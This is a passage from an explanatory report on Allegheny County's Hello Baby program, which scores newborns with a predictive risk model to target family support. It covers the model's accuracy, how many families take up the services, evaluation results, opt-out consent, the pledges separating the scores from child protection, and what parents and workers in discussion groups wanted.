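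Every family with a newborn can use the county's phone line and other basic services. *Hello Baby*, Lysy's retelling of a federal report, describes how the score determines what else the county offers. Families who score 17 or 18 hear from a neighbourhood family centre. Those who score 19 or 20 get intensive support, which can include help with rent, childcare or treatment. The model uses 59 items of data to estimate the chance that a court will remove the child before the age of three. It leaves out records that exist only for people on low incomes, such as records of Medicaid-funded services.

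The county reports an accuracy of 92% on the ranking measure, compared with 76% for the AFST. The task is easier because most newborns are at very low risk, whereas the AFST ranks only children who have already been reported. The county also says that the 5% of newborns with the highest scores include 54% of those later removed, and that 20% of this top group are removed. Out of 1,000 newborns, the top group would therefore contain 50, of whom about ten would later enter foster care and 40 would not. Eight or nine of the other 950 would also enter foster care. An error rate of four in five in the top group would be alarming if each family faced an investigation, but it matters much less if the result is an unneeded offer of diapers.

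Many families do not take up the offer. Lery and Benatar (2026) report in *Hello Baby* that by 2023, outreach staff had contacted 79% of the highest-need families, and 41% of those they reached enrolled. Of the families who enrolled, 36% used further services. Multiplied together, these figures suggest that about 12% of the highest-need families used further services.

Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, compared babies born during the programme with those born earlier. They found fewer investigations and fewer confirmed findings of maltreatment, but no clear change in foster care placements, which the model predicts. In its grant application, the county had planned a randomised trial (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020), which would have given stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, especially for a programme that began during the pandemic. Huhr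 and colleagues say the effect would have to last before they could make a stronger causal claim.

### Consent and scoring at birth

Dare and Gambrill's defence of the AFST counts against scoring newborns. They argued that a hotline call gives the county some reason to look into a family's records without consent, but that a birth does not. Hello Baby's opt-out is meant to address this objection. Parents receive a notice in hospital and a postcard at home, and have two weeks to refuse before the county runs the model.

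Another reviewer, Deborah Daro of the research centre Chapin Hall, questioned this "passive consent". According to the county's summary, Daro considered it appropriate only where the risk is minimal and written consent is impractical, and asked whether an institutional review board had approved it. The county replied that it has no such board and that running the model does not commit parents to anything.

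That reply is convincing only if the score stays separate from child protection. The county has pledged never to use it in investigations, and describes the programme on its *Hello Baby* web page as "unaffiliated with child protective services". But the same department runs both, and it expected about 40% of families eligible for the most intensive help to be already involved with child welfare when the baby was born. The county also concedes in its FAQ that accepting services could lead to a report, because visiting professionals must report suspected maltreatment. Many mothers hesitate to ask for help for this reason, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2023). The fall in investigations is some evidence that the extra visits have not caused a large rise in reports.

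Veale wanted the pledge to be legally binding so that outsiders could enforce it. In the FAQ, the county commits to a binding pledge, but in the formal response it only refers the idea to a task force. The county also promises in the FAQ not to keep the scores on file, but says in the response that it will keep them permanently in a database for research. Veale points out that even if the county deleted the scores, anyone with the model and a family's records could calculate that family's score again.

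The opt-out period can itself harm a child by delaying the county's use of the model, usually until four to six weeks after birth. Huhr and colleagues report that babies under 30 days old account for 12% of foster care admissions nationally. For these babies, the offer comes too late. Hospitals can refer families sooner, and in October 2023 the county added a second model that scores those referrals immediately. This leaves no two-week period for parents to opt out, so staff would have to ask them directly.

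### What parents and workers asked for

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held discussion groups with 35 people, most of whom reacted badly to risk models. Most participants were child welfare workers or parents whom agencies had investigated. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Some parents described visits very different from the helpful inquiry Dare and Gambrill had in mind. One said that workers had stripped her child naked and searched her kitchen cabinets.

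Participants wanted strict rules on what agencies may do with data, regular evaluations, and a say for affected families in whether and how agencies use the tools. Several wanted to use the data to evaluate the agency itself. One worker argued that six earlier cases are evidence that the agency failed to help six times, not evidence about the parents. Others proposed a tool that would tell teachers and doctors when not to make a report. Some liked the idea of using scores to offer services, as Hello Baby does, but others feared this would increase surveillance.

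Many of the participants' proposals needed no algorithm, including smaller caseloads, better training and pay, changes to reporting laws, and giving the money directly to families. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use predictive risk models at all. Not every participant agreed. Two workers wanted to keep the tools but abolish the child welfare system, while one parent wanted to abolish the tools and reform the system.

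Consulting affected people does not always produce clear guidance. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers. The participants slightly preferred a model that is equally accurate for each group over one that ignores race or one that flags an equal share of each group. When comparing individual children, they seldom agreed on which ones should be treated alike.

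The discussion groups are not representative either. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 participants through an organisation for parents affected by the system, and most of the others through contacts in social work. They excluded children and found few adults who had been in foster care. People whom an agency failed to protect as children might weigh a needless investigation against a missed one very differently.
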